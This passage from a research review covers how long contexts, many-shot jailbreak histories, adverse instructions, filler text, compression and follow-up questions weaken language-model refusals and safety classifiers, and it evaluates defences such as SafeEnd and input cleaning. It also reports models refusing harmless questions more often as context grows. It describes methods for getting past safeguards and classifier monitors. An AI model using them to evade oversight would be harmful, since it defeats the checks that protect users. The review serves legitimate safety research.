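Ackerman and Panickssery did change the slope by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations. These were a mixture of ordinary chats, number-sequence puzzles, and histories full of harmful answers or insults. Each harmful history ended with the assistant breaking the pattern and replying properly.

They combined this with input cleaning, in which the company running the model deletes from the user's text any control tokens that mark speakers. A user can still make up speaker labels to replace them, so the tests of input cleaning and half of the harmful training histories used made-up labels.

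The table gives safe-response rates in percent after 48 examples (28 for the third set of questions), with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

| Test set | No defence | Cleaning only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions 1 (source also used in training) | 56 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| Harmful questions 2 (new source) | 71 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Harmful questions 3 (new source) | 79 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
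| Insults (source also used in training) | 4 | 27 | 100 | 99 |

A second judge, GPT-4 Turbo, agreed to within three points everywhere except on insults with cleaning only, where it rated 46% of responses safe. Cleaning worked almost perfectly on the harmful questions, but Ackerman and Panickssery suspect this is partly because the model is small and weak, and may not recognize made-up labels as a conversation at all, though a larger model might.

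For insults, the slope went from −0.013 to 0.001, practically flat. On both new sets of harmful questions it ended slightly above zero, so additional examples made harmful answers a little less likely. It stayed clearly negative only on the first set, where, with made-up labels, training changed it from −0.022 to −0.013. The researchers project that the trained model would begin giving harmful answers on this set at around 256 examples, which would take about 32,000 tokens, four times the context window they used.

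Ackerman and Panickssery tested whether the trained model could still learn from harmless examples by giving it a puzzle that it could solve only by working out the rule from 1 to 64 examples. It did essentially as well as the original model. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one simple task, and the training data included number puzzles specifically to preserve this skill.

The trained model also refused fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Its clearest drawback was in long, friendly conversations, where the judges, comparing replies side by side, preferred the original model's in 52 to 59% of cases and the trained model's in 18 to 23%. The trained model explained less and used fewer lists. When the judges rated replies one at a time, they called the trained model's appropriate 1 to 9 percentage points less often, but these differences were not statistically significant.

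### Why the slope moved in one study only

Ackerman and Panickssery credit the histories with made-up labels. Without them, they report, the trained model did not generalize beyond its training set.

The studies also differ in the range of lengths they covered, which matters at least as much. The Llama training used histories with 8 to 49 examples for harmful questions and 8 to 65 for insults, and the tests used no more than 48. Anil and colleagues trained on at most 10 examples and tested on up to 30. The Llama result therefore shows that training can flatten the curve over the lengths it covers, even for new questions. It does not show whether the curve stays flat at lengths the training did not cover, which was the original problem. Repeating the Llama training with at most 10 examples and then testing on 48 would check this with relatively little compute.

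The amount of training might also matter. Arora and colleagues trained small language models on artificial text from five sources, then trained them further on text from only one. A little further training changed the model's prior but left its knowledge of the other sources intact. More training reduced that knowledge, though larger models needed more training before this happened. They suggest that the further training of real assistants may be too small relative to their pretraining to do more than shift the prior, which would fit a higher intercept with the same slope.

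Arora and colleagues' explanation does not fit the contrast between Claude and Llama very well, however. Llama's 4,000 training conversations, each within an 8,192-token window, come to at most about 33 million tokens, a small fraction of the billion used on Claude. The explanation would work only if the Claude model was so much larger that a billion tokens affected it less than 33 million affected Llama.

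Training on short inputs can protect against long ones in at least one related case, that of adversarial suffixes, which are strings of tokens that an attacker optimizes and adds to the end of a request. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) proves, for a simplified kind of network, that a model needs training only on suffixes of length proportional to √M to resist suffixes of length M. In experiments on real language models, harmful-response rates rose with √M divided by the training length, as the theory predicts.

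The same rule may not apply to example dialogues, because a longer suffix gives the attacker more tokens to optimize, whereas each additional dialogue demonstrates the harmful behaviour again. If the rule did apply with a similar constant, training on 10 dialogues should have been more than enough for a test on 30, since √30 is about 5.5.

### Defences added when the model answers

Some defences change how a model replies and need no further training. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more computation for reasoning before they answered. In one set of tests, many-shot text was meant to make the model give a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, such as 42 whatever the question. More reasoning generally made this less likely to succeed, without any training against such text. Results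 on harmful requests were mixed, so the benefit for refusals is less certain. The researchers attribute the mixed results to ambiguity, because people often disagree about whether a reply is harmful, whereas a sum has one right answer.

Adding text to the context takes fewer resources than training the model. When Anil and colleagues placed the 20 refusals ahead of 205 harmful examples, Claude 2.0's harmful-response rate fell only from 61% to 54%. When they instead placed a warning before the history and a short reminder after the request, the rate fell to 2%.

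Their main text describes this as a test on deception requests, while their appendix describes 256 questions from all the harm categories. The appendix is probably right, because Claude 2.0's rate on deception alone was 73% and its average over the four categories was 59%. They did not measure how the warning affected responses to harmless requests, and it may make a model refuse some of those too.

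In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present SafeEnd, a method that adds one fixed example, a harmful question with a refusal, at the end of the prompt, after the user's request. It doesn't require access to the model's weights, so an application developer can use it with a commercial model. The table compares SafeEnd with adding ten refusals to the prompt, showing the percentage of harmful responses on HarmBench.

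| Model | No defence | Ten refusals | SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5 | 55.0 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5 | 34.0 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 9.7 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 | 9.8 | 4.2 |

Chen and colleagues label these as results after 32 harmful examples, but elsewhere they report that Llama's rate reached 63.5% at 64 examples and that Qwen's rose from 22.0% at 32 to 39.5% at 256. The rates given for the two undefended models may therefore be their peaks, which would exaggerate the improvement at 32 examples. The low rates with SafeEnd seem more reliable, since they stayed at about 4% or less on both models up to 256 examples.

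SafeEnd also did better on Llama than two methods that fine-tune the model on multi-turn safety data, which left rates of 28.0% and 25.0%. The extra example added about 0.05 seconds to a reply on Llama. Scores on mathematics, general knowledge and long documents fell by less than one point on all four models.

Refusals of harmless requests rose slightly on Llama, from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test and from 8.0% to 8.4% on another. On Qwen, they rose from 1.6% to 3.2% on one of the tests. The harmful-response rates are based on Llama Guard 3's classifications. Chen and colleagues call for tests against attackers who adapt to the defence.

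### Why the last position works best

Llama's harmful-response rate was much lower when the same safe example came later in the context. The rate was 58.0% with the example at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle of the harmful examples and 4.2% with it at the end.

Chen and colleagues explain SafeEnd by comparing examples to fine-tuning. They found that a model's internal representation of a fixed harmful request drifted steadily as they increased the harmful examples from 1 to 16, away from the region typical of harmful requests and towards that of harmless ones. In their account, each example has roughly the effect of one small training step, and a refusal is a step in the opposite direction. For a request x with representation Z(x), they write the total shift as

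ΔZ(x) ≈ ΔZ_harm(x) + ΔZ_safe(x).

But a sum is the same in any order, so this formula predicts that the safe example should work equally well in all three positions. They add that a single refusal can outweigh dozens of harmful examples because safety training makes models respond especially strongly to refusals. If so, a refusal at the start should have caused a drop of more than 5.5 points. Another of their formulas, which updates the model's effective weights token by token, does depend on order, but they do not use it to derive any advantage for the last position.

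A more basic difficulty is that models such as Llama and Qwen process text from left to right, so the representation of each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. A refusal placed after the request cannot change how the model represented the request, only what happens later, when the model starts to write. The drift may well be real, but SafeEnd cannot work by reversing it at the request itself.

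The simplest form of the Bayesian account also has trouble explaining why order matters, because it adds up evidence regardless of position. In the 2026 tests on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, one safe example counted about a third as much as a harmful one. The weak effect of safe examples at the start of the context fits that ratio, but their effect at the end is far larger.

Closeness to the reply seems a better explanation, because harmful-response rates fall steadily as the safe example moves towards it. The model mostly still answers harmless requests, so it isn't merely copying the latest reply. The refusal may instead work as a reminder to judge the request, as the closing part of the warning text may have done on Claude 2.0. Anil and colleagues always used the opening warning and the closing reminder together, so we can't tell from their result which part mattered. It would help to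 test each part alone, and to put a harmless question and answer where SafeEnd puts its refusal. If the harmless pair also lowered the harmful-response rate, much of the benefit would come from interrupting the pattern just before the reply.

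## Long contexts filled with unrelated text

The many-shot experiments of 2024 could not fully separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the added length. Filling the context with unrelated text tests the effect of length more directly. If a model refuses less often after 100,000 tokens of essays or meaningless Latin, it cannot have learned to answer harmful requests from that text, so the length itself is a plausible cause.

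### The same length with different numbers of examples

*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) first varied the number of harmful dialogues that fit into the same space. About 128,000 tokens held 128 long dialogues, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. The paper tested six open 2024 models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families on 50 harmful requests, after discarding any that a model had answered without a history. Each request therefore counts for two percentage points.

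The table gives harmful-response rates, in percent, for the two models that changed most. Each cell lists results for long, medium and short dialogues, in that order.

| Approximate tokens | Number of dialogues | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 8 / 32 / 128 | 4 / 4 / 2 | 6 / 2 / 68 |
| 64,000 | 64 / 256 / 1,024 | 22 / 7 / 4 | 3 / 4 / 31 |
| 128,000 | 128 / 512 / 2,048 | 92 / 87 / 64 | 88 / 85 / 80 |

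For Qwen2.5 7B, context length mattered more than the number of dialogues. The model answered 92% of requests harmfully after 128 long dialogues, but 2% after 128 short ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that context length is the main factor and that the number of dialogues only shifts the point at which the rate starts to fall.

Llama 3.1 70B fits this conclusion only at the longest setting. At about 8,000 tokens, its rate was 68% with short dialogues and 6% or less with the other sets, so length cannot explain the difference. The other four models stayed at 14% or below at 128,000 tokens, whichever set filled the context.

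That length is also the most these models support, so the jump might depend on how close a model is to its limit rather than on the number of tokens. Testing a model with a million-token window at 128,000 tokens would help separate these explanations.

### Harmless and meaningless filler

Kim and colleagues then varied the context's content, using harmless dialogues, an equal mix of harmful and harmless dialogues, essays, and dummy Latin text written either as dialogues or as continuous prose. In each cell below, the first number is the harmful-response rate at about 128,000 tokens and the second is the highest rate at any length tested.

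| Content | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful dialogues | 87 / 87 | 0 / 10 | 85 / 85 |
| Half harmful, half harmless | 50 / 50 | 0 / 28 | 68 / 93 |
| Harmless dialogues | 71 / 71 | 2 / 22 | 33 / 90 |
| Dummy dialogues | 10 / 23 | 4 / 40 | 76 / 76 |
| Essays | 68 / 68 | 0 / 44 | 15 / 91 |
| Dummy prose | 18 / 18 | 5 / 42 | 95 / 95 |

On the Llama models, the highest rates with harmless or meaningless text were about the same as those with harmful dialogues, or higher. On Qwen2.5 7B, harmful dialogues had the largest effect and dummy text had little, so the content still mattered for that model.

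More filler did not always mean fewer refusals. With essays as filler, Llama 3.1 70B's compliance rate peaked at 91% at about 8,000 tokens, then dropped to 15% at 128,000. The researchers describe a common pattern in which compliance peaks early, declines, and rebounds near the maximum length.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the model learns from the examples to answer harmfully. The team also found no consistent advantage for histories that mixed topics, whereas Anil and colleagues had found that variety helped. The team suggests that its examples, which came largely from public datasets, may have been less novel to the models than freshly written ones.

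Repeating a single dialogue 512 times also worked on Llama 3.1 70B. The success rate averaged 79% with a harmful dialogue and 85% with a harmless one, although it varied widely between runs. Kim and colleagues propose that long histories give models a general tendency to respond, whatever the examples are about.

Their test of Llama 3.1 8B before its training as an assistant may reconcile the two sets of findings. At that stage, harmful dialogues made harmful answers more likely and harmless dialogues did not, as the many-shot account predicts. After assistant training, the model resisted harmful dialogues better but was more vulnerable to harmless ones. Llama 3.1's developers had reported using supervised training to defend it against many-shot histories. Training may have weakened the effect of harmful examples while leaving, or even creating, a vulnerability to harmless ones.

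### What the opening instruction contributed

All the rates in the two tables above come from prompts that opened with an adverse instruction telling the model to disregard its safety rules. With no dialogues, that instruction alone led Qwen2.5 14B to answer 36% of the requests harmfully, and adding one harmful dialogue raised this to 79%. A long context made harmful answers rarer for this model. At 128,000 tokens, the rate was 14% with harmful dialogues and 4% with harmless ones.

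The instruction came at the very beginning, so it may have lost influence as more text followed it. This would explain the decline after the early weak point, but not the rebound.

Kim and colleagues also ran the medium-length harmful dialogues under a safe instruction, which asked the model only to be a helpful chatbot. These are the harmful-response rates in percent.

| Model | 64 dialogues | 256 dialogues | 512 dialogues |
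|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 10 | 92 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2 | 4 | 78 |

The early weak point is gone, but a sharp rise remains at the end of the window. The rise is large in two models, moderate in a third and absent in the two smaller Llamas.

The detailed results show that harmless filler can weaken refusals when an adverse instruction comes first, and that harmful dialogues can do so without one. They do not include harmless filler under the safe instruction, so they don't show whether filler is enough by itself, which is the question that matters most for someone who has only pasted a long document into a chat.

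The speaker labels may explain why Kim and colleagues reported zeros for Llama 3.1 8B, while Ackerman and Panickssery got many harmful answers from the same model with at most 48 examples. Kim and colleagues marked the speakers with plain words, which resemble the made-up labels that almost eliminated harmful answers to such questions in Ackerman and Panickssery's study.

The judge is another source of uncertainty. GPT-4o labeled each reply as harmful or not, using instructions that focused on whether the model had accepted or rejected the request. Its labels were about 96% accurate on 500 sample exchanges from existing datasets. But replies written at the limit of a context window may be confused or off-topic, and GPT-4o could label some of these harmful because they don't reject the request.

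The team also compared harmful-response rates with negative log-likelihood on Llama 3.1 8B. As examples were added, the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers fell steadily, while the harmful-response rate stayed near zero at most lengths. The team prefers the rate because of this difference and because negative log-likelihood tends to fall as contexts get longer anyway. Some of the downward trend in many-shot curves may therefore reflect context length.

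### Newer models and clearly stated requests

More recent results suggest that length alone has little effect on whether most current models refuse, at least up to 64,000 tokens. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, mainly studied harmful aims scattered through a long text, but their control condition is directly relevant to length. They tested 15 models on 100 complete harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, placing each request inside background text and following it with a neutral question.

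On average, 100% of replies were safe with no background text, 96% with 16,000 tokens and 95% with 64,000. Eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, stayed at 96% or higher even at 64,000 tokens. Gemini 3 Flash was the main exception, falling from 100% to 72% and then 55%. Excluding that model, the average at 64,000 tokens would have been 97%.

This control is somewhat lenient. The judge scored replies from 1 to 5, and Fu and colleagues counted only a 5 as harmful, so partial help counted as safe. A model that overlooked the request in the background text would also have counted as safe. Still, if refusals generally weakened as much as they did in Llama 3.1 70B, the control should have shown it in more than one model out of 15.

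*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) controls for length in another way. It studies agents (language models that carry out tasks with tools) that can consult records of their past work. These records made the agents less safe. When the researchers replaced the records with the same amount of descriptive detail in the system instructions, the systematic loss of safety disappeared, so the content of the records was responsible rather than the extra tokens.

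Documents related to the request differ from unrelated filler because they can supply material for a harmful answer. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) paired 1,543 risky instructions with web documents on the same subject, averaging 5,424 words. With the document, the safe-response rate fell from 94% to 77% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 74% to 13% for Llama 3.1 8B. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, because a case with a document counted as safe only if the model replied safely both when the instruction came first and when it came last. A model with an independent 80% chance of replying safely each time would score 64% on that measure. The scoring alone cannot account for Llama's fall to 13%.

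### Agents with padded tasks

Agents often work with very long contexts because tool output and earlier steps pile up. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested four models on AgentHarm, a set of harmful multi-step tasks that an agent carries out with simulated tools, such as a search engine or a social media account. They chose the easiest version, which includes detailed instructions and a hint about which tool to call first, so that failures would come from the unrelated text added to the context rather than from the difficulty of planning.

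They added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of filler before or after each task. The filler was random tokens, passages of fiction, encyclopedia text related to the type of harm, or descriptions of other tasks. They used a model judge to identify refusals and a rubric to score each run from 0 to 1 on how much of the task the agent completed.

With random tokens after the task, refusal rates moved in different directions:

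- GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without filler and nearly 40% with 200,000 tokens.
- Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and fell. The abstract gives about 10% at 200,000 tokens, while the results section describes the rate as half its starting level, which would be about 40%. The two statements conflict, so the safest conclusion is that the rate at least halved.
- GPT-5 refused at a high rate throughout, although the longest filler it could handle was 150,000 tokens.
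- DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often up to 50,000 tokens and then more often as it approached its limit of 128,000.

Both models were losing the ability to do the tasks at all in long contexts, so these numbers are doubtful evidence that long contexts made GPT-4.1-nano safer and Grok 4 Fast more dangerous. On harmless tasks, GPT-4.1-nano's score fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, although its context window nominally holds two million.

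An agent given a harmful task can refuse it, complete it, or try and fail. Suppose an agent refuses 80 tasks out of 100, completes 15 and fails at 5. After a lot of unrelated text is added to its context, it refuses 40, completes none and fails at 60. Its refusal rate has halved, but it has done less harm. Something similar may have happened with Grok 4 Fast, whose scores on harmful tasks also dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens.

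An increase in refusals is just as ambiguous, because a model that has lost track of the task may say it cannot continue, and a judge may count this as a refusal. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. GPT-4.1-nano refused less often with 800,000 tokens of filler than with 200,000, even though its performance kept getting worse, so its refusals did not depend simply on either danger or confusion.

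Some models, including Grok 4 Fast, also refused harmless tasks. Comparing the refusal rates for harmful and harmless tasks at each context length would be more informative than either rate alone, because if both rise together, the model has probably not become better at recognizing harm.

The timing of an agent's refusal also matters, because the agent may gather information or take an action before it stops. Most refusals came immediately, but in a small share of cases the model had already called at least one tool. Refusal rates include both kinds without separating them. Long filler made the delayed refusals relatively more common, especially for Grok 4 Fast.

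Both the type and the position of the filler affected performance. GPT-4.1-nano scored highest on harmful tasks when the filler was fiction, followed by related text, random tokens and other tasks. For both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, filler after the task reduced performance faster than filler before it. The researchers suggest that models struggle to connect an instruction with actions that come much later in the context. In most chats the newest request comes last, so the results for filler after the task may have little relevance to them.

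Comparisons between the four models are rough. GPT-5 often offered a harmless alternative instead of refusing outright, which the usual judge missed, so the team evaluated GPT-5's responses with a different judge and stricter criteria. They also accessed the models through commercial services, whose own safety filters may have caused some refusals.

### Refusals that have nothing to do with harm

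*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, July 2026) reports that refusals of harmless questions also increase with context length, as expected if length can cause refusals without any danger being involved. Eliav generated a reference work about a fictional universe, with thousands of star systems, guilds and creatures, and gave models between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of it. Some questions asked the model to confirm a false premise, such as the wrong diameter for a star. The correct answer was in the text. The table shows how often each model declined to answer, in percent.

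| Model | 2K | 16K | 64K | 128K | 256K | 512K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 14 | 70 | 90 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 6 | 32 | 22 | 58 | 79 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 35 | 25 |
| Qwen 27B | 1 | 0 | 13 | 36 | – | – |
| Qwen 35B | 4 | 10 | 9 | 15 | – | – |

Every model declined to answer far more often at its longest setting than at its shortest, though the rise was not perfectly steady. The questions differed between lengths, so Eliav also asked a fixed set of 20 at every length, and the models still declined more often as the length increased. They rarely agreed with the false premise and mostly stopped answering instead.

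Difficulty in finding the facts only partly explains why models decline to answer. At 64,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 still answered at least 98% of ordinary factual questions correctly, yet it declined 70% of questions with a false premise. Eliav suggests that developers may have trained models to avoid confident mistakes, which would make declining the safer choice when they are unsure. He did not test this, but proposes comparing models before and after assistant training.

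The text in this experiment was relevant to the questions, so it was not strictly filler. The result still matters for padded safety tests because it shows that a long context can raise refusals by tens of percentage points even when the questions are harmless. GPT-4.1-nano's increase in refusals on AgentHarm could have a similar cause.

### Screening classifiers and dilution

Besides relying on refusals, many companies run a safety classifier over messages or replies and block what it flags. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested whether 15 such classifiers still work on long text, counting the strict and loose settings of the same model separately. They embedded short safe and unsafe passages in harmless encyclopedia text and increased the total length from 256 to 32,768 words.

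On average, the share of unsafe passages that the classifiers caught fell by 50 points between the shortest and longest texts, while the share of safe passages that they correctly passed fell by only 1.3 points. Longer text therefore mostly made the classifiers miss unsafe passages, though a few also began to produce output in the wrong format.

| Classifier | Caught at 256 words (%) | Caught at 32,768 words (%) |
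|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 84 | 69 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 92 | 50 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66 | 15 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 56 | 7 |
| WildGuard 7B | 86 | 0.1 |

Adding filler both lengthens the text and reduces the unsafe passage's share of it, which the researchers call dilution. A 160-word passage makes up more than half of a 256-word text but only about 0.5% of a 32,768-word text.

To separate the effect of length from that of dilution, Chen, Wu and Hu built a second set of texts consisting entirely of copies of the unsafe passage, so that length could increase without dilution. Detection fell from 85% to 68% on this set, compared with a fall from 76% to 25% with harmless filler. The difference suggests that dilution accounts for roughly two thirds of the loss with harmless filler. This estimate is approximate, because hundreds of copies also give a classifier hundreds of chances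 to detect the same passage.

Measurements inside six of the classifiers support this explanation. Attention determines how much weight a language model gives each earlier token when it produces the next one. As the filler grew, attention to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of three to five. Hiding the filler from these models and leaving only the unsafe passage visible raised detection from 48% to 70%. Leaving only an equal amount of filler visible instead lowered it to 24%. Shortening the text therefore helped only if the unsafe part remained.

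Something similar may happen inside models that answer requests. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that in Qwen3 14B, an internal signal linked to refusal weakened as unrelated reasoning text grew from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens, while harmless requests were largely unaffected. But a chat model's task is easier than a classifier's in one respect, because it usually has to judge the last message, while a classifier must find an unsafe passage anywhere in the text. This may be why most of the models Fu and colleagues tested kept refusing clearly stated requests at lengths where many classifiers fail.

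Dilution also affects how far we can trust other studies of conversation history, since many of them use classifiers as judges. Salmani and Lewis used Llama Guard 4, and the SafeEnd study used Llama Guard 3. A classifier that reads a whole long conversation may miss an unsafe reply, which would make the model look safer than it is. *CompanionSafe* found the opposite error, false alarms, in whole conversations. Showing the judge only the request and the reply would avoid most of the dilution, but would also remove useful context.

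A simple remedy is to cut the text into pieces of 64 to 512 words, check each one, and flag the whole text if any piece looks unsafe. Combined with settings chosen for each length, this raised the average score of six classifiers by 22 points over five test sets. On many-shot histories, detection rose from 74% to 100%. The method needs more computation and barely helped classifiers that already worked well on long text. It can also miss harm that is apparent only when several pieces are read together.

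The decline also occurs with filler other than encyclopedia text. Detection by the six classifiers fell by 41 points with real conversations, 35 with computer code and 33 with Chinese text.

### Compressing the request

Compression is one way to avoid long contexts. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, tested a method in which a separate network turns text into a short series of vectors (lists of numbers) that the language model reads in place of the original tokens. Developers normally compress long documents this way and leave the user's question as ordinary text.

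Nguyen and Lin tested whether preserving the meaning of a request is enough to preserve the refusal. They compressed the entire user request and gave the model only the compressed version, with no long document or conversation.

It was not, for any of the four small open models tested. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests the models refused on the researchers' own test set and on HarmBench.

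| Model | Own set, original | Own set, compressed | HarmBench, original | HarmBench, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 63 | 11 | 58 | 17 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 21 | 9 | 29 | 24 |
| Llama 2 7B | 97 | 86 | 99 | 77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 37 | 84 | 48 |

These models are from 2023 and 2024, and the size of the drop varied widely. Nguyen and Lin attribute the drop to the compressing networks' training, which rewards them for keeping the information needed to reconstruct the text, but not for keeping whatever features lead the language model to refuse. In Llama 2 and Mistral v0.2, the internal signal that normally accompanies a refusal largely disappeared after compression, which fits this explanation.

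The models could still refuse. When the researchers added a correcting vector to the compressed request, Mistral v0.2's refusal rate on AdvBench rose from 20% to as much as 81%, above its 63% rate with the original text. When they applied the correction only where a small classifier detected unsafe content, refusals of harmless requests stayed near zero.

The experiment doesn't show what happens when software compresses an old conversation but leaves the new request in plain text, which is closer to how people would use the technique. The results also don't cover the written summaries that some chat systems substitute for early messages, because a model reads those as ordinary tokens. Testing either case would require giving a model the same harmful request after a full history and after its compressed version.

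## Short medical conversations with follow-up questions

In most of the experiments so far, researchers wrote the history themselves or padded it. In real chats, someone who gets a refusal usually just rephrases the request, so the history is short and the model wrote half of it. Jamil and Schmitt (2026) tested this in *TAF-MED* with thousands of three-turn conversations in which a user wants to treat a serious illness without seeing a doctor.

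### Building 4,000 conversations

The test has 500 scenarios, 50 for each of ten kinds of medical problem, such as infected wounds, fever in infants and diabetic emergencies. In the first message, the user describes serious or life-threatening symptoms, says they plan to self-treat, and asks for help with medication. The user then asks two follow-up questions with the same aim. Some are about what is usual in general or for another patient, while others are about practical matters such as the dose, an alternative or what to request at a pharmacy. The user never gives up the plan or reports seeing a doctor.

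One language model drafted 550 scenarios, and another flagged 193 of them for possible problems. The team revised or replaced most of these and dropped 50. Two physicians reviewed all 500 remaining scenarios. Every model received the same three user messages regardless of its replies, and its earlier replies stayed in the history.

Eight models each completed all 500 scenarios once in July 2026, which gave 4,000 conversations and 12,000 replies. The researchers gave the models no system instructions or tools and switched off extended reasoning where they could, so the same models might behave differently in a consumer app.

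GPT-4o labelled each reply safe, leaky or unsafe based on the conversation up to that point. An unsafe reply recommends or confirms a drug, gives a dose, proposes a usable substitute or helps the user obtain the medicine. A leaky reply mentions relevant medication without doing any of these things. Adding a warning doesn't change the label, so a reply that names the usual antibiotic and urges the user to go to hospital today is still unsafe. The rates therefore measure how often a reply would help the user carry out the plan, which is a stricter standard than whether it would hurt anyone.

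The two physicians labelled 400 of the conversations without seeing GPT-4o's labels or the models' names. GPT-4o matched their agreed labels on 94.3% of replies, but it was unreliable on the "leaky" label and missed some unsafe replies. It found at least one failure in 66.0% of these conversations, while the physicians found at least one in 70.5%, so the failure rates for all 4,000 conversations are probably a little low. Agreement was 96% at turn one and 93% at both later turns, so labelling errors cannot explain the large changes between turns.

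### Five figures from the same conversations

The table gives unsafe rates in percent. The last column gives the number of safe first replies, on which the collapse rate is based.

| Model | Any turn | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Collapse | Safe first replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 35.6 | 14.8 | 25.8 | 12.0 | 24.4 | 418 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 | 16.2 | 40.4 | 21.4 | 38.8 | 417 |
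| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.8 | 20.0 | 52.0 | 34.6 | 48.5 | 398 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.2 | 20.4 | 65.8 | 56.0 | 67.4 | 396 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 80.8 | 33.8 | 72.2 | 59.6 | 70.9 | 327 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 86.6 | 24.8 | 73.4 | 71.0 | 81.9 | 371 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.6 | 55.0 | 83.4 | 83.4 | 79.5 | 219 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.2 | 25.8 | 91.2 | 86.4 | 96.2 | 369 |
| All | 71.6 | 26.4 | 63.0 | 53.1 | 61.4 | 2,915 |

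If testing had stopped after the first message, the share of conversations with an unsafe reply would have been 26.4%. After two more messages, it was 71.6%.

| Conversations out of 4,000 | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe at this turn | 1,054 | 2,521 | 2,122 |
| Unsafe for the first time | 1,054 | 1,585 | 225 |
| Unsafe at this turn or earlier | 1,054 | 2,639 | 2,864 |

Models were more likely to give a first unsafe reply at the first follow-up than at the second. Of the 2,946 conversations with no unsafe reply at turn one, 54% had one at turn two. Of the 1,361 that still had none, 17% had their first at turn three.

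The collapse rate leaves out the 1,054 conversations that were unsafe from the start and the 31 that began with a leaky reply. Of the remaining 2,915 conversations, 1,789 (61.4%) became unsafe, 1,565 at turn two and 224 at turn three. If leaky replies also counted as failures, the collapse rate would be 70.7% and the any-turn rate 78.7%.

These totals depend on the settings. Jamil and Schmitt had earlier run most of the models with less uniform settings, and GPT-5.4's collapse rate was about 18 points higher then. In the final run, every model showed the rise from turn one to turn two.

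### Why the unsafe rate fell at turn three

Between turns two and three, 651 conversations went from an unsafe reply to a safe or leaky one, and 252 went the other way. This net change of 399 conversations lowered the unsafe rate from 63.0% to 53.1%. The any-turn rate kept rising because it still counts the 651 as unsafe.

Among conversations that began safely, the share of unsafe replies fell from 53.7% at turn two to 43.3% at turn three. The mix of follow-up types doesn't explain this drop, because the turn-three mix would have produced 53.8% if each type had kept its turn-two rate.

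Most of the fall came from questions about what is usual in general or for other people. Their unsafe rates fell from 63–80% at turn two to 48–53% at turn three. Rates for the practical questions barely fell, and the rate for questions about dose rose from 34% to 40%. A possible explanation is that many models had already named a drug at turn two, so they had little new to add in answer to another general question but could still give a dose.

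In one published conversation, a reply counted as safe for this reason. Claude Opus 4.6 refused at turn one, listed antibiotics at turn two, and at turn three declined to repeat them because it had already named them. GPT-4o labelled the last reply safe, although the user could still read the list above it. The researchers don't report how many of the 651 were like this.

Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned to a fully safe reply after about half of their unsafe replies at turn two, compared with 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4% for Llama 4 Maverick. Much of the dip therefore comes from models that were already among the more cautious.

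### How the ranking changed

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe first replies less often than GPT-5.4 Mini (25.8% against 33.8%). But when the first reply was safe, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unsafe reply later in 96.2% of conversations, against 70.9% for GPT-5.4 Mini. A developer who compared the two on a single-turn test would therefore have chosen Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it did worse over three turns.

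The way the collapse rate is calculated could explain part of such a reversal. A model that refuses more often at first has more borderline cases included in its rate, and these may collapse most easily. Gemini had 42 more safe first replies than GPT-5.4 Mini. But even if all 42 were borderline cases that collapsed, removing them from Gemini's 355 collapses would leave 313 out of 327, which is still 96%. The turn-two rates, which cover the same 500 scenarios for both models, also differ widely, at 91.2% and 72.2%.

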